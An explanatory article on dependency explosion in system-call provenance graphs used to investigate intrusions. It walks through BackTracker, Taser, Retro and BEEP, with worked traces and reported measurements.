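# Dependency explosion in whole-system provenance graphs

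## How system logs become a causal graph

A provenance graph records how activity on a computer could have spread its effects. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are logged events through which one node could have influenced another. After a break-in, security investigators start from something suspicious, such as an altered system program, and run a backward trace through the graph to find everything that could have led to it. They then run a forward trace to find everything the intruder's actions could have affected. Researchers use the term whole-system provenance when the graph covers all activity on a machine from start-up.

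Traces through these graphs tend to grow until they include far more objects than were involved in the attack. Researchers call this dependency explosion, or sometimes "dependence explosion". It happens because the operating system can record data entering and leaving a program, but not what the program does with the data in between, so an investigator has to assume that any earlier input could have affected any later output. Many links in the graph are therefore false dependencies, meaning that no relevant information passed between the objects they connect.

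### Objects, events and the direction of an edge

A process is a running program. To reach the disk or the network, it has to make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each such request is a system call. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, count 407 system calls in version 6.14 of the Linux kernel. An audit log records each call that matters to an investigation, with the process that made it, the object it acted on and the time.

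*PIDSMaker* (2026), a framework for building intrusion detectors, defines the resulting graph in the usual way, as a directed graph whose nodes are processes, files and sockets (a socket is a program's end of a network connection). Each edge has a call type and a timestamp, and points in the direction the information moved, regardless of which side started the transfer. When a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process, even though the process started the read.

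| What happens | Typical system calls | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts another process | fork, clone | parent → child |
| A process reads a file or loads it as a program | read, execve | file → process |
| A process writes a file | write | process → file |
| A process receives network data | recvfrom | socket → process |
| A process sends network data | sendto, sendmsg | process → socket |
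| Two processes share memory | clone | both directions |

Most of these conventions go back to BackTracker, which Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan presented in *Backtracking Intrusions* in 2003. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of the field by Inam and colleagues, credits it as the first demonstration that provenance could be used to investigate intrusions. BackTracker identifies a file by its inode number, the file system's internal label, so an intruder cannot prevent BackTracker from tracing a file by renaming it. It treats the name as a separate object, because swapping the names of the current and backup password files changes what programs read without changing the contents of either file.

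Once two processes share memory, or a process has mapped a file into its memory, reads and writes to that memory are ordinary machine instructions that bypass the kernel, so the log doesn't record them individually. BackTracker represents these accesses as a single long event. It assumes, for example, that a mapped file and the process can affect each other, in whatever direction the access permissions allow, from the mapping until the process exits.

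### Why investigators log at this level

Application logs are easier to interpret than system-call logs. A web server's log names the page a visitor requested, while a system-call log shows only data arriving on a socket. But application logs contain nothing about the programs an attacker brings along, as King and Chen point out, and an attacker with administrator rights can switch them off. Sekar, Kimm and Aich add in *eAudit* (2024) that no application log covers what an attacker does in a remote login session. Network logs lose most of their value once the attacker encrypts the traffic. A log of every machine instruction would be complete, but an administrator could not interpret it quickly.

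Logging system calls is a compromise. Every program, including the attacker's, has to make them, and subverting the kernel is harder than gaining administrator rights. Inam and colleagues also say that the choice of logging point affects whole-system coverage. Logging through the kernel's security hooks can begin before the first ordinary program runs, so every later activity can be traced back to the machine's first process. The standard audit services that watch system calls start too late for that.

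The drawback is that the logs give a coarse view. BackTracker treats each application as a whole and cannot separate activities inside it. The logs also omit the data that a process reads or writes. The eAudit logger, for example, records 80 kinds of system call with all their arguments except this data. An investigator can therefore see that a process read a certain file at a certain moment, but not what data it read.

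### A backward trace, step by step

BackTracker's EventLogger records events while the machine runs, and its GraphGen builds the graph after the attack. The administrator supplies a detection point, which is an object in a bad state and the earliest time she knows it was bad.

GraphGen then reads the log from the last event to the first. Each object in the growing graph has a time threshold, the latest time at which an event could still matter for that object. For each event, GraphGen checks whether it affected an object already in the graph, no later than that object's threshold. If so, GraphGen adds the event's source to the graph and sets the source's threshold to the time of the event. If not, it ignores the event.

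King and Chen illustrate this with nine events. The detection point is file X at time 10.

| Time | Event | What GraphGen does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Process A creates process D | Ignores it: D is not in the graph |
| 7 | Process C reads file 2 | Ignores it: C is not in the graph yet |
| 6 | Process C writes file X | Adds C, threshold 6 |
| 5 | Process C reads file 1 | Adds file 1, threshold 5 |
| 4 | Process A creates process C | Adds A, threshold 4 |
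| 3 | Process A reads file 0 | Adds file 0, threshold 3 |
| 2 | Process B writes file 2 | Ignores it: file 2 is not in the graph |
| 1 | Process B writes file 1 | Adds B, threshold 1 |
| 0 | Process A creates process B | Adds an edge from A to B; A is already there |

The search keeps six of the nine events and drops process D and file 2. C read file 2 at time 7, but only after it had written X, so nothing from file 2 can have reached X by that route. A search that ignored time would have included file 2.

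Real events take time, so the full algorithm treats them as intervals. Suppose an object has threshold t, and a process affected it from time x to time y. The process joins the graph if x < t, and its threshold becomes the smaller of t and y. If B's write to file 1 had lasted from time 1 to time 7, B would have joined with threshold 5 instead of 1, and any input B received before time 5 would have become a possible cause of the damage to X. Long events, such as the shared-memory ones, therefore produce larger graphs.

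Recent tools state the same idea as a condition on pairs of edges. *ProGQL* (Shao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a graph query language, defines an edge e1 from u1 to v1 and an edge e2 from u2 to v2 as dependent if v1 = u2 and e1 started before e2 ended. Applied pair by pair, this condition is slightly looser than BackTracker's threshold. For example, if three consecutive edges in a path last from time 5 to 6, 1 to 7, and 2 to 3, each adjacent pair passes the test, even though the first event began after the third ended and so can't have influenced it. BackTracker excludes the first event because it carries the smaller threshold, time 3, along the chain.

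### A forward trace on the same events

King, Mao and colleagues, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (2005), extended BackTracker to trace forward as well as backward through the same log. In a forward trace, an event joins the graph if its source was already affected when the event happened, and an object's threshold is instead the earliest time the attack could have reached it. In their example, an intruder replaces the program that lists files with one that also sends users' private files to a collection site. A forward trace from the replacement shows whose files leaked.

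Suppose the backward trace above convinces an investigator that process B was the intruder's foothold from time 0. She reads the nine events in chronological order and adds file 1 at time 1 and file 2 at time 2, since B wrote both. She adds process C at time 5, when it reads file 1, and file X at time 6. At time 7 C reads file 2, which adds an edge between two objects already in the graph. She leaves out the events at times 3, 4 and 8 because B never affected A, directly or indirectly. File 2 played no part in compromising file X, but it also needs to be cleaned up.

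Both directions rely on the happens-before relation, which Leslie Lamport defined for distributed systems. One event can have influenced another only if a chain of steps leads from the first to the second, but the existence of such a chain does not prove influence.

Forward traces are harder to contain than backward traces. In King and Chen's example, an intruder changes the password file. Everyone who logs in afterward reads that file, so every file those users then modify counts as possibly contaminated. An intruder who wants to hide can also touch every file on the system.

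### The conservative rule

In the small example, C read file 1 at time 5 and wrote X at time 6, and GraphGen made file 1 a possible cause of the damage. The log does not show whether any of file 1 went into X. C might have read its display settings from file 1 and filled X with data from somewhere else. GraphGen still links them, under a rule that underlies the rest of this subject: **an output of a process may depend on every input that the process received earlier.** Inam and colleagues explain that the system log does not show what happens inside a process, so the investigator has no grounds for leaving out any earlier input.

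The rule protects against missing a true cause. If information passed from the intruder's download to the altered program, and every step is in the log, the backward trace contains the whole path. Sekar and colleagues say the benefit of coarse system-call logs is an analysis that "won't miss any of the effects of an attack".

That guarantee covers only logged flows, and many flows can go unlogged. King and Chen did not track what they call low-control events, such as creating a name in a directory, which let an attacker affect another process but give little control over it. If they had tracked name creation, any process that listed the shared folder /tmp would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a name there. An intruder who steals a password and logs in with it a week later also breaks the trail, because the link between the two sessions is the intruder's memory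 of the password. An intruder who controls the kernel can act without producing any meaningful events.

Current loggers also drop events under load. Houssel and colleagues benchmarked four systems that build provenance graphs, each at its default settings, and found that they lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads. The eAudit logger lost none, but it emits a raw stream of calls and leaves graph construction for later. They also describe a race condition that an attacker can exploit. In 69% of Linux system calls, the program passes at least one argument as a pointer into its own memory, and it can change the contents after the logger reads them but before the kernel acts on them. The log then records a harmless file while the kernel opens another. Even a cautious tracing rule cannot recover a cause that the logger dropped or recorded incorrectly.

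The rule makes the graph less precise. Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013), attribute the problem to long-running programs, which take in many inputs and produce many outputs. *ProTracer* (2016) likewise attributes an excess of false causal links to the conservative assumption. King, Mao and colleagues had already noticed that if an intruder compromises a network service that handles all its requests in one process, the intrusion appears to depend on every request the service has ever received. They noted that many services of the time reduced the problem by starting a new process for each request or every few requests, which kept the inputs apart. Later researchers tried to get the same separation inside a single process by dividing its execution into units.

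### What BackTracker cost and what it had to filter

King and Chen tested BackTracker on honeypots, decoy machines left open to attack, which ran Linux 2.4 inside a virtual machine. On lightly used machines, logging caused no measurable slowdown and produced at most 0.017 GB a day. They also attacked their own machine while it served a web benchmark and repeatedly compiled the Linux kernel. Under that load, logging added 9% to running time, and the compressed log grew by 1.2 GB a day.

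These figures are old and a poor guide to the cost today. Sekar and colleagues found that auditd, the standard Linux audit service, slowed programs fivefold or more when it logged system calls in the detail that provenance requires. It also wrote 26 GB during a three-minute run of a mail-server benchmark. Their own eAudit brought the overhead back down to 4–5% of processor time on the two benchmarks they used for comparison.

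Even on a honeypot, an unfiltered backward trace returned too much to read. In March 2003, King and Chen noticed that someone had altered the login program on their honeypot. The day's log held 155,344 objects, and the trace reduced them to 5,281. Many of those remained because one of the researchers had logged in several times that day to look for intruders, and the graph connected those sessions to the attacker's.

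One of the connections ran through /var/run/utmp, the file that records who is logged in. The login program reads and writes this file at every login, so each new session depends on all the sessions before it. King and Chen accept that this is a true dependency, since data does pass between sessions, but it gives an investigator almost no useful information. GraphGen's default rules ignore the file, along with the list of mounted disks, the record of last logins and the administrator's command history. They also hide files that nobody wrote during the period under study, and helper processes that take input only from their parent and return a result.

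With these rules on, 24 objects and 28 events remained, few enough to follow by eye. The attacker had come in through the web server, downloaded a kit of altered system programs and saved it under an innocuous name. Later, one of the researchers found the strange file and ran it out of curiosity. Running it replaced the login program.

Hiding unwritten files or helper processes cannot cut an attack path that lies within the log, but ignoring a named file can if the intruder passed something through it. King and Chen therefore expected administrators to run GraphGen several times with different filters and periods. They also suggested tracing from several detection points and keeping only what the traces share, which tends to reveal the early part of an attack. For the 2005 work, King, Mao and colleagues added one to three rules for each network service they used, including one to ignore the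 file in which the file-transfer server lists its own processes.

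## Why almost everything ends up linked

Suppose a process reads an input, writes an output, reads another input, writes another output, and continues like this for n rounds. Under the conservative rule, the first write may depend on one read, the second on two, and the last on all n. The number of candidate input-output pairs is therefore

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

Suppose each write depends only on the read just before it, as when a server answers one request at a time. Then only n of the n(n + 1)/2 pairs are true dependencies, a share of 2/(n + 1).

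| Rounds (n) | Logged events | Candidate pairs | True pairs | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| 225 | 450 | 25,425 | 225 | 0.88% |

The log grows in proportion to n, but the number of candidate pairs grows with the square of n. For an investigator who traces only the last output, the odds are 1 in 10 or 1 in 225, and they halve each time the number of rounds doubles.

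Real programs don't all behave like this. In a program that adds up all its inputs, every candidate pair would be a real dependency. Jeyaraman and Atallah (2006), in *An empirical study of automatic event reconstruction systems*, measured how often the conservative rule is wrong. They ran ten open-source command-line tools through test suites that executed 110,882 system calls. For every pair of calls in a run, they compared the rule's result with that of dynamic slicing, which traces individual machine instructions to find which earlier ones influenced a result. The rule missed no dependency that slicing found. Its average false-positive rate ranged from 31.78% for wget, which downloads files, to 95.6% for gpg, which encrypts them.

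The directory-listing command ls had a false-link rate of 85%. Given two directories, ls reads and prints the first before it reads and prints the second. The rule therefore makes the contents of the first directory a possible cause of everything ls prints about the second. Jeyaraman and Atallah suspect that such loops, along with recursion, account for much of the error, though they call this analysis preliminary. Their tests included no multi-threaded servers. Slicing can miss indirect influences, so a few of the links they counted as false may be real.

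Lee and colleagues expect short-running programs to cause little dependency explosion, because a short run usually does one job. The ls result is a partial counterexample, but a command that exits after one listing still has far fewer inputs to mix up than a browser that stays open all day.

### From one process to the whole machine

False dependencies multiply when processes read each other's outputs. Suppose a process reads ten inputs before writing its last output, each input was written by a different process that had itself read ten inputs, and so on further back. A backward trace from that output picks up 10 inputs at the first step, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third. If each output used only one input, only three of those 1,110 inputs are true causes.

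This is close to a worst case. Time thresholds remove inputs that arrived too late, and processes on a real machine share many inputs, so the trace soon reaches objects it already contains. Growth then slows because the trace already holds most of what was active on the machine before the detection point.

Chaining processes adds work even when it adds no new inputs. If one process passes ten items in turn to a second, which handles each as it arrives, the 55 candidate pairs become 220 candidate routes from an original input to a final output. A third process raises the number to 715, though only ten of the routes are real.

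Most nodes contribute little to this growth. *ProHunter* (2026), which presents a system for hunting long-running intrusions, reports that over 99% of nodes in OpTC, a public dataset of computer activity, have fewer than ten edges. It uses the term "dependency explosion nodes" for the small minority that have very many neighbors or links to distant parts of the graph. A trace can stay small while passing through many sparse nodes, then reach one of these and take in everything around it.

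Files can be hubs too. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* gives the password file as an example. A more extreme example is /dev/null, a special file that discards whatever programs write to it. Many programs read and write /dev/null, so a simple tracing rule links them, although no data can pass between them through it.

### Large logs, false links and irrelevant links

Discussions of dependency explosion often treat problems that need different remedies as one. For example, *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (Saito, 2025) attributes it to the massive size of audit logs and to simple linking rules that bring in routine activity. Saito mentions graphs with over a million edges, but an edge count does not measure how many of the edges are false.

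Log size affects storage and search time, but it doesn't determine how many false dependencies a graph contains. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, a survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), cites an estimate of about 70 petabytes of logs a year for a bank with 20,000 computers, or 3.5 terabytes per computer. A process that reads one unchanging file a million times produces a huge log but has only one distinct source. The ten-round process above produces 45 false pairs from just 20 events.

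Compressing the log does nothing about false dependencies. Removing them takes evidence about what happened inside the process.

Other links are real but useless to the investigator, such as those through the login-record file that BackTracker's rules ignore. These links would appear even in a perfect record of every machine instruction, so leaving them out is a judgment about what matters to the attack.

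### One phishing email and 225 connections

Lee and colleagues staged an attack on a user who keeps the email client pine and the web browser firefox open all the time. In 29 minutes he visits 11 websites and views 14 emails. One of the emails is a phishing message, and he clicks its link. A trojan called blackhole then downloads to his computer, runs, and opens a back door for an attacker.

Later an administrator notices a strange process and traces it backward. The administrator can easily see that the command shell, bash, started the process from a file in the downloads folder, and that firefox wrote that file. But firefox had been running for some time, and the graph contains 225 connections that could have supplied the file, only one of which was to the malicious site.

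Suppose she gets past the browser anyway. When the user clicked the link, pine started a second firefox process only to pass the link to the firefox already running. The trail therefore leads to pine, where she faces the same difficulty, because pine had read many emails before it started that process. Each email also adds a delivery chain of three sendmail processes and one procmail process.

Lee and colleagues built the graph in four ways. Plain audit applies the conservative rule to the system-call log. The file-offset method also records which bytes of a file each process accessed, and links two processes through the file only if they accessed some of the same bytes. The socket-interval method splits a process's history wherever the process reads from a new network connection. Their own system, BEEP, divides each program's run into units at boundaries it finds in the program's main loops.

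| Method | Processes | Files | Communication channels | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain audit | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| File offsets | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| Socket intervals | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 |
| Units (BEEP) | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

The graph built from units contains the phishing email, the malicious site and the path between them. File offsets removed nothing. Socket intervals removed more than 200 channels but also broke the true path, so the administrator could no longer trace the trojan back to the phishing email.

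### A forward trace through a shell's history

The second case comes from a test in which a volunteer used a laptop for 24 hours. In the 13th hour, a colleague of the researchers attacked it from another machine. He scanned the laptop's open ports, found a vulnerable file-transfer server and exploited it to get a shell with administrator rights. He installed a back door, reconnected through it and collected information about the system and its user. Then he edited .bash_history, where bash records the user's commands, to remove his traces.

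The user learned of the back door at the end of the day. Even with plain audit, the backward trace produced a small graph that showed the correct entry point, because no process between the break-in and the back door had run for long.

The forward trace, however, reached 348 processes and 512 files, joined by 2,135 edges. Every time the user opened a shell after the attack, bash read the altered history file, so under the conservative rule that shell counted as affected. So did everything the shell started, including compilers, editors and the browser, and the files those programs accessed. With units, the graph had 4 processes, 1 file and 4 edges, showing only the intruder entering through the back door and changing the history file.

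The difference depends on the claim that the history bash reads at startup doesn't affect the programs the user launches afterward. This is usually true, but a user can press the up arrow to rerun an old command, and an intruder could plant a command in the history. That command would pass through bash's memory, where BEEP didn't monitor accesses, so BEEP would probably miss the link between the history file and the launched program.

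Lee and colleagues also chose 100 files at random from those accessed during the 24 hours and traced each one backward. For 74 of them, the plain-audit graph was more than ten times the size of BEEP's. The plain-audit graphs had 786 edges on average, and BEEP's had 67. The comparison covers one machine on one day and uses BEEP's graphs as the reference, so any true link that BEEP missed would make plain audit look worse than it was.

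### Why the simple fixes failed

In the phishing case, choosing whichever of the 225 connections was closest in time to the file's creation would wrongly identify a connection to Google as the source. Firefox loads several pages at once, so their network reads interleave. It also delays file writes by queuing them for another part of the program to handle. Between the malicious page and the file write, 21 harmless connections were active.

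Timing also failed to identify the source in a third test, which involved a leak by an insider. An employee opened three secret files in the text editor vim, copied text from the first into a web page and saved the page. Vim's most recent read before the save was of the third file, which he had not leaked. The company's web server then served 38 connections, and plain audit could not show which of them transmitted the secret.

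Tracking each thread separately can miss true links and still leave many false ones. A thread is one of several strands of execution that run side by side within a process. In Firefox, one thread displays the page and another writes the file, so the tracker misses the link between the page and the file unless it also follows the request between the threads. Large programs also keep pools of threads and reuse each one for unrelated requests, so many of the false links within a thread remain.

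*Forensic analysis of file system intrusions using improved backtracking* (Sitaraman and Venkatesan, 2005) proposed using file offsets, but these help only when programs access different parts of a file. Pine reads the whole email, Bash reads the whole history, and Vim reads the whole file, writes its changes to a temporary copy, and renames that copy to replace the original. In all three of Lee and colleagues' cases, the file-offset graph was the same size as the plain one.

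Sitaraman and Venkatesan also tried to look inside the process with static slicing, which analyzes source code to find the statements that could influence a given output. Jeyaraman and Atallah found that it removed all the false positives for locate, a file-search tool, but hardly any for the archiving program tar, lowering the false positive rate from 93.01% to 92.59%. For wget, it raised the rate from 31.78% to 64.94%. They used one analysis tool at its default settings, so a better configured tool might produce fewer false positives.

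The socket-interval method depends on a program finishing with one connection before it starts the next. It misses connections between threads, as it did in firefox, and it can't separate the emails in pine, because pine reads them from files. In the history-file case it removed nothing, because an affected shell had started firefox, so firefox counted as affected from the start.

### Taser's choice between two kinds of error

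Socket intervals come from Taser, an earlier system that used them with more success. Taser, which Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) describe in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, aims to repair a machine's files after a break-in. It traces forward from the attack, undoes the changes it marks as affected and keeps the rest. A false dependency therefore makes Taser undo legitimate work, and a missed dependency leaves part of the attack in place.

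Taser offers a range of tracing policies. The conservative policy follows every kind of link. The next one ignores signals and other direct messages between processes, and the others also ignore reads of file attributes (such as permissions), then of file names, then of file contents. Even the most optimistic policy still follows links from an affected process to any process it starts and anything it writes, from an affected file to any process that runs it, and from an affected connection to any process that reads from it.

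Goel and colleagues tested these policies on a web server running Gallery, a photo-album application, with simulated users active for about a week. They staged six incidents and worked out the correct repairs by examining every changed file by hand. The table gives the errors for three of the incidents when recovery began a week later. The first number in each cell is how many legitimate changes were wrongly undone, and the second is how many of the attacker's changes the policy missed. The snapshot column shows the result of undoing everything since the attack.

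| Incident | Correct repairs | Snapshot | Ignore signals and messages | Also ignore attributes and names | Also ignore contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal file storage | 507 | 4,154 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Altered database | 3 | 2,557 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Intruder in the photo album | 39 | 4,982 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Photo album, without socket intervals | 39 | 4,982 / 0 | 701 / 0 | 701 / 0 | 126 / 0 |

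The last two rows show that socket intervals can work well in a suitable setting. Gallery ran on the Apache web server, whose worker processes served one connection after another, much as the method assumes. Splitting the processes' histories at each new connection cut wrongly undone changes from 701 to 11 under the two more cautious policies.

No policy was best in every incident. Goel and colleagues suggest running several and comparing the results. A repair that all of them produce is probably correct, and in these tests the differences were few enough for an administrator to settle by hand.

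These results also depend on white lists, which name files that can be read without marking the reader as affected. By default, Taser's more cautious policies ignored reads of device files, login records and shell histories. Goel and colleagues had to add more files after seeing the first results. For example, Gallery reads a common data file on every connection, so after the intruder's upload changed that file, all later visitors counted as affected until the researchers added it to the list.

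White-listing a file can hide part of an attack, as it did in the illegal-storage incident. The attacker created an administrator account for himself by writing to the password files. Taser marked every later login because each one read those files, so Goel and colleagues put the files on the white list. Two days after the attack, the attacker logged in through his new account and downloaded two more pictures. The two more optimistic policies missed the pictures. The most cautious policy tested caught them, but only because his session also touched a home directory that the attack had created.

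Taser still repairs a white-listed file that an attacker has changed. A tracer that leaves the file out altogether would also lose the change itself, which was part of the attack in the .bash_history case. Lee and colleagues add that an intruder can deliberately pass information through configuration and log files, since administrators are most tempted to exclude those. A machine has many such files, and someone has to decide whether to exclude each one.

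Kim, Wang and colleagues at MIT criticized Taser more harshly in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010). They write that it wrongly rolls back hundreds or thousands of files, and that the white lists meant to prevent this let an attacker bypass it. Their system, Retro, undoes the attack and reruns later actions that the attack might have affected, but skips any whose relevant input is the same without the attack. For example, if an intruder adds a line to the password file, a login that depends only on Alice's line need not run again.

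Retro repaired the damage from all the attacks in the Taser paper with no false positives or false negatives. It increased running time by 35–127% and produced 4–150 GB of logs a day, depending on the workload.

### Across several machines

In the same year as Taser, King and colleagues extended tracing from one computer to a network. They matched each packet that one machine sent with its arrival at another, using the network addresses and the packet's sequence number. They treated each match as a link between the sending and receiving processes.

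Provenance graphs could become extremely large. In one example, an intruder breaks into an internal file server from another machine, then uses the file server to browse the department's website before launching a worm. A backward trace from the worm reaches the machine the intruder came from. It also reaches the web server, because the web server sent pages to the file server. From there, the trace can continue to every other client that had affected the web server before it sent those pages.

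To keep the graphs manageable, King and colleagues had to choose which packets to follow. One of their rules, "highest process, most recent packet", selects the earliest process in the backward graph that received network data, and then the last packet that process received. The rule suits a simple worm, which breaks into a service and starts a shell at once. In a test with the Slapper worm, four web servers generated 95,943 objects and about 1.6 million events in 20 minutes. The finished graphs contained 171 objects and 251 events.

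An attacker who knows the rule can defeat it by letting an innocent request arrive between the break-in and the next step. The rule is also ambiguous when several network services sit at the top of the graph. King and colleagues therefore tried following only packets flagged by Snort, a program that watches network traffic for known attack patterns. On a network of 12 machines with 814,262 objects, this led them to every compromised machine and left 420 objects and 19 packets to examine. Snort also flagged seven packets from failed break-in attempts, but these didn't harm the result. An attack that Snort didn't recognize would have been harder to follow.

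Email needed another method because mail programs run for a long time and handle many messages. King and colleagues modified the mail server exim to link incoming network data to each email's identifier, and modified pine to report which email the user was reading. If the user then saved an attachment or launched a program, the tracer attributed that action only to the current email. With these changes, they traced a test virus from an infected machine back through the mail server to the machine that had sent it.

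Pine was also the email client in the phishing case, where the same modification would probably have identified the one bad email. But the modification works only for pine, so Firefox and every other long-running program on the machine would have needed their own changes.

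## Splitting a program's run into units of work

King and colleagues changed pine by hand to make it report which email the user was reading. BEEP, which produced the smallest graphs in the phishing and shell-history cases, does a similar job automatically for many programs. It works on the compiled program, so it needs no source code, and it uses a few sample runs to find where one unit of work ends and the next begins. An output then depends only on the earlier inputs in its own unit and on the inputs of any unit that passed work to it.

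Splitting a run into units can only work if long-running programs have a structure that divides naturally. Lee and colleagues checked 51 servers and 43 programs with a user interface on Linux, written in languages that included C, Java and Python. All 94 run on event-handling loops, in which the program waits for a request, a keystroke or a mouse click, handles it, and goes back to waiting. In 12 of the interface programs, the loop is in a shared library such as GTK+ rather than the program's own code. The sample consisted of popular open-source programs, so it is weaker evidence about commercial software.

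### Finding the loops

A large program contains thousands of loops, and most have nothing to do with handling requests. Some read the command line at startup, and others free memory at the end. BEEP keeps a loop only if it is at or near the top level of loop nesting and its body makes system calls that take in or send out data.

To check this, BEEP runs the program under an analysis tool that records every loop iteration and every system call. Lee and colleagues used one to three of these training runs per program, covering its most common uses. A training run takes 10 to 200 times as long as a normal one, but it happens before the program is put into use.

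Pine shows why BEEP has to look below the top-level loop. Its outermost loop starts a new iteration only when the user changes screens, such as by leaving the list of messages. A second loop inside it handles what the user does on that screen. If BEEP used only the outer loop, all the emails opened in one visit to the list would fall into the same unit, and a file saved from the second email would appear to depend on the first. Lee and colleagues therefore set BEEP to examine two levels of loops, which was enough for every program they tested.

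The table shows how much these conditions narrow the search in five of their 14 test programs. The last two columns cover the memory instructions discussed below.

| Program | All loops | Loops in top two levels | Unit loops | Memory instructions linking units | Instructions BEEP marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 25,564 | 1,863 | 9 | 671 | 2 |
| Pine | 5,513 | 155 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Vim | 4,359 | 292 | 1 | 412 | 6 |
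| Bash | 1,840 | 179 | 1 | 38 | 0 |
| Apache | 1,294 | 31 | 2 | 67 | 2 |

### Rejoining a request that crosses threads

In a simple program, one iteration is a complete job. The text-based browser w3m, for example, finishes handling one keystroke or click before it checks for the next. The remote-login server sshd starts a new process for each connection. The ordinary audit log already records this, so BEEP can treat the new process as a unit and connect it to the iteration that started it.

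In Apache, a listener thread accepts a connection, writes a record of it in memory and puts the record on a queue. A worker thread takes the record off the queue and handles the request. Each thread has its own loop, so a request passes through two units, one in the listener and one in a worker. If BEEP left these units separate, a backward trace from the worker's output would stop at the worker instead of reaching the connection the listener accepted.

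The two units are connected through memory, which the audit log doesn't record. BEEP therefore has to track some memory accesses, but it can't track all of them. For example, after handling a request, each Apache worker adds an entry to a shared log buffer. To do so, it reads the value that the previous update stored for how full the buffer is, then changes that value. Data does pass from each update to the next, but if BEEP counted this as a link, every request would depend on all the requests before it, and the dependency explosion would return in full.

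Lee and colleagues call the link through the queue a workflow dependency, because it follows a piece of work through the program. They call the link through the log buffer a low-level dependency. Memory management and statistics collection also create low-level dependencies.

BEEP separates the two by looking at which objects each instruction touches during the training runs. It records every object that the program allocates on the heap, the area of memory for data created as the program runs. Then it notes which units access each object, and through which instructions. It keeps an instruction if the instruction touches a different object in each unit and those objects connect one unit to another. It rejects an instruction that touches the same object in unit after unit. Here is the result for two requests in a simplified Apache log:

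| Instruction | During request A | During request B | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener writes the connection record | Record A | Record B | Yes |
| Worker reads the connection record | Record A | Record B | Yes |
| Worker updates the log buffer | Log buffer | Log buffer | No |
| Worker updates internal statistics | Statistics | Statistics | No |

In the real Apache, 31 of the 67 instructions passed this test. Many of them access different fields of the same record, so BEEP marks only one write in the listener and one read in the worker.

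This sparing use of markers also gives some protection against incomplete training. Suppose a program writes a web address into each record and, when encryption is on, overwrites the address and adds another field. If the training runs never used encryption, BEEP marks only the first write. With encryption on, the worker reads the address left by the second write, but the first write still happens and leaves its marker, so BEEP joins the right units.

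The test is a rule of thumb about how programs use memory, and it can reject a true dependency. For example, if a program adds up all its inputs, the same instruction updates the running total in every unit, as with Apache's log buffer, so BEEP would discard a real link.

### Marking the program and reading the log

BEEP next rewrites the compiled program to emit a marker at the start of each iteration of a unit loop and at each memory access BEEP has selected. Each marker is a system call made only for the log. BEEP uses kill, which normally sends a signal to a process, with special argument values. The standard audit service records these calls in the same log as ordinary events. A unit marker contains the loop's number, the iteration and the nesting level, and a memory marker contains the address.

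An investigator then traces backward much as in BackTracker, except that the search also tracks units. In an example from Lee and colleagues, process 399 has written a suspicious file called keylog. Because the search runs backward, it reaches each unit's marker before the unit's events.

| Line | Event | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Process 399 writes keylog | Starts here |
| 11 | Process 273 receives data from address Z | Ignores it: process 273 is not involved |
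| 10 | Marker: process 135, loop 2, iteration 1 | Notes the current unit of process 135 |
| 9 | Process 135 starts process 399 | Adds the edge and marks this unit as relevant |
| 8 | Process 135 reads memory location M | Starts looking for the write to M |
| 7 | Process 273 reads the file hosts | Ignores it |
| 6 | Marker: process 135, loop 1, iteration 3 | Notes a new unit |
| 5 | Process 135 writes memory location M | Marks this unit as relevant |
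| 4 | Process 135 receives data from address Y | Adds address Y |
| 3 | Marker: process 135, loop 1, iteration 2 | Notes a new unit |
| 2 | Process 135 writes memory location N | Ignores it: no relevant unit read N |
| 1 | Process 135 receives data from address X | Ignores it: this unit is not relevant |

The search ends with address Y as the only outside source. The conservative rule would also have included address X, because process 135 received data from X before it started process 399.

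BEEP still applies the conservative rule inside each unit, so the size of the units limits how precise the graph can be. The finished graph shows the investigator ordinary processes, files and connections instead of units, but each process node represents only the relevant units.

### The stolen file

The insider leak that defeated the timing-based methods shows units working across two programs. The company let employees view secret files on its premises but not copy them. The employee pasted the secret text into a web page, then edited a second page to link to it. From home, he visited the company's website and downloaded the text.

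The plain audit graph contained 11 files, 38 connections and 51 edges, but it did not show which of the three secrets had leaked or to whom.

BEEP's graph had four files, one connection and six edges. It led from the first secret file through vim to the web page, and from there through the web server to the employee's home address. Vim keeps open files in memory buffers, and the employee copied and pasted in different iterations of its main loop. BEEP could connect the two actions because it had marked six memory instructions in vim. In the web server, one unit read the page and another sent it, so BEEP had to rejoin units there too.

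### How much smaller the graphs become

Lee and colleagues report that BEEP's graphs were on average 40.93 times smaller for the three staged attacks and 13.5 times smaller for 100 randomly chosen files. The random files are a better guide to everyday use because nobody picked them to illustrate the problem. In their graphs, network connections fell the most, from an average of 201 per graph to 11, while files fell from 188 to 18.

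The markers themselves added less than 1.4% to running time, and less than 1% in most programs. These figures exclude the overhead of the underlying audit service, which *ProTracer* reports as up to 43%.

Lee and colleagues report that logs grew by 12.28% on average. Growth ranged from 0.6% for bash to 37.1% for firefox, where several units in several threads handle each request and all of them emit markers. On the laptop that a volunteer used for 24 hours, BEEP's markers took up 101 MB of a 700 MB log.

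Later results with browsers were much less favorable. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) describes a tracing system that some of BEEP's designers helped build and that an independent team attacked in five exercises over four years. On Firefox 54, the system's first version of unit markers added an average of 452% to running time in three browser benchmarks, and 3,984% to storage. In another test that opened Firefox 100 times, the markers made up more than 95% of all logged system calls.

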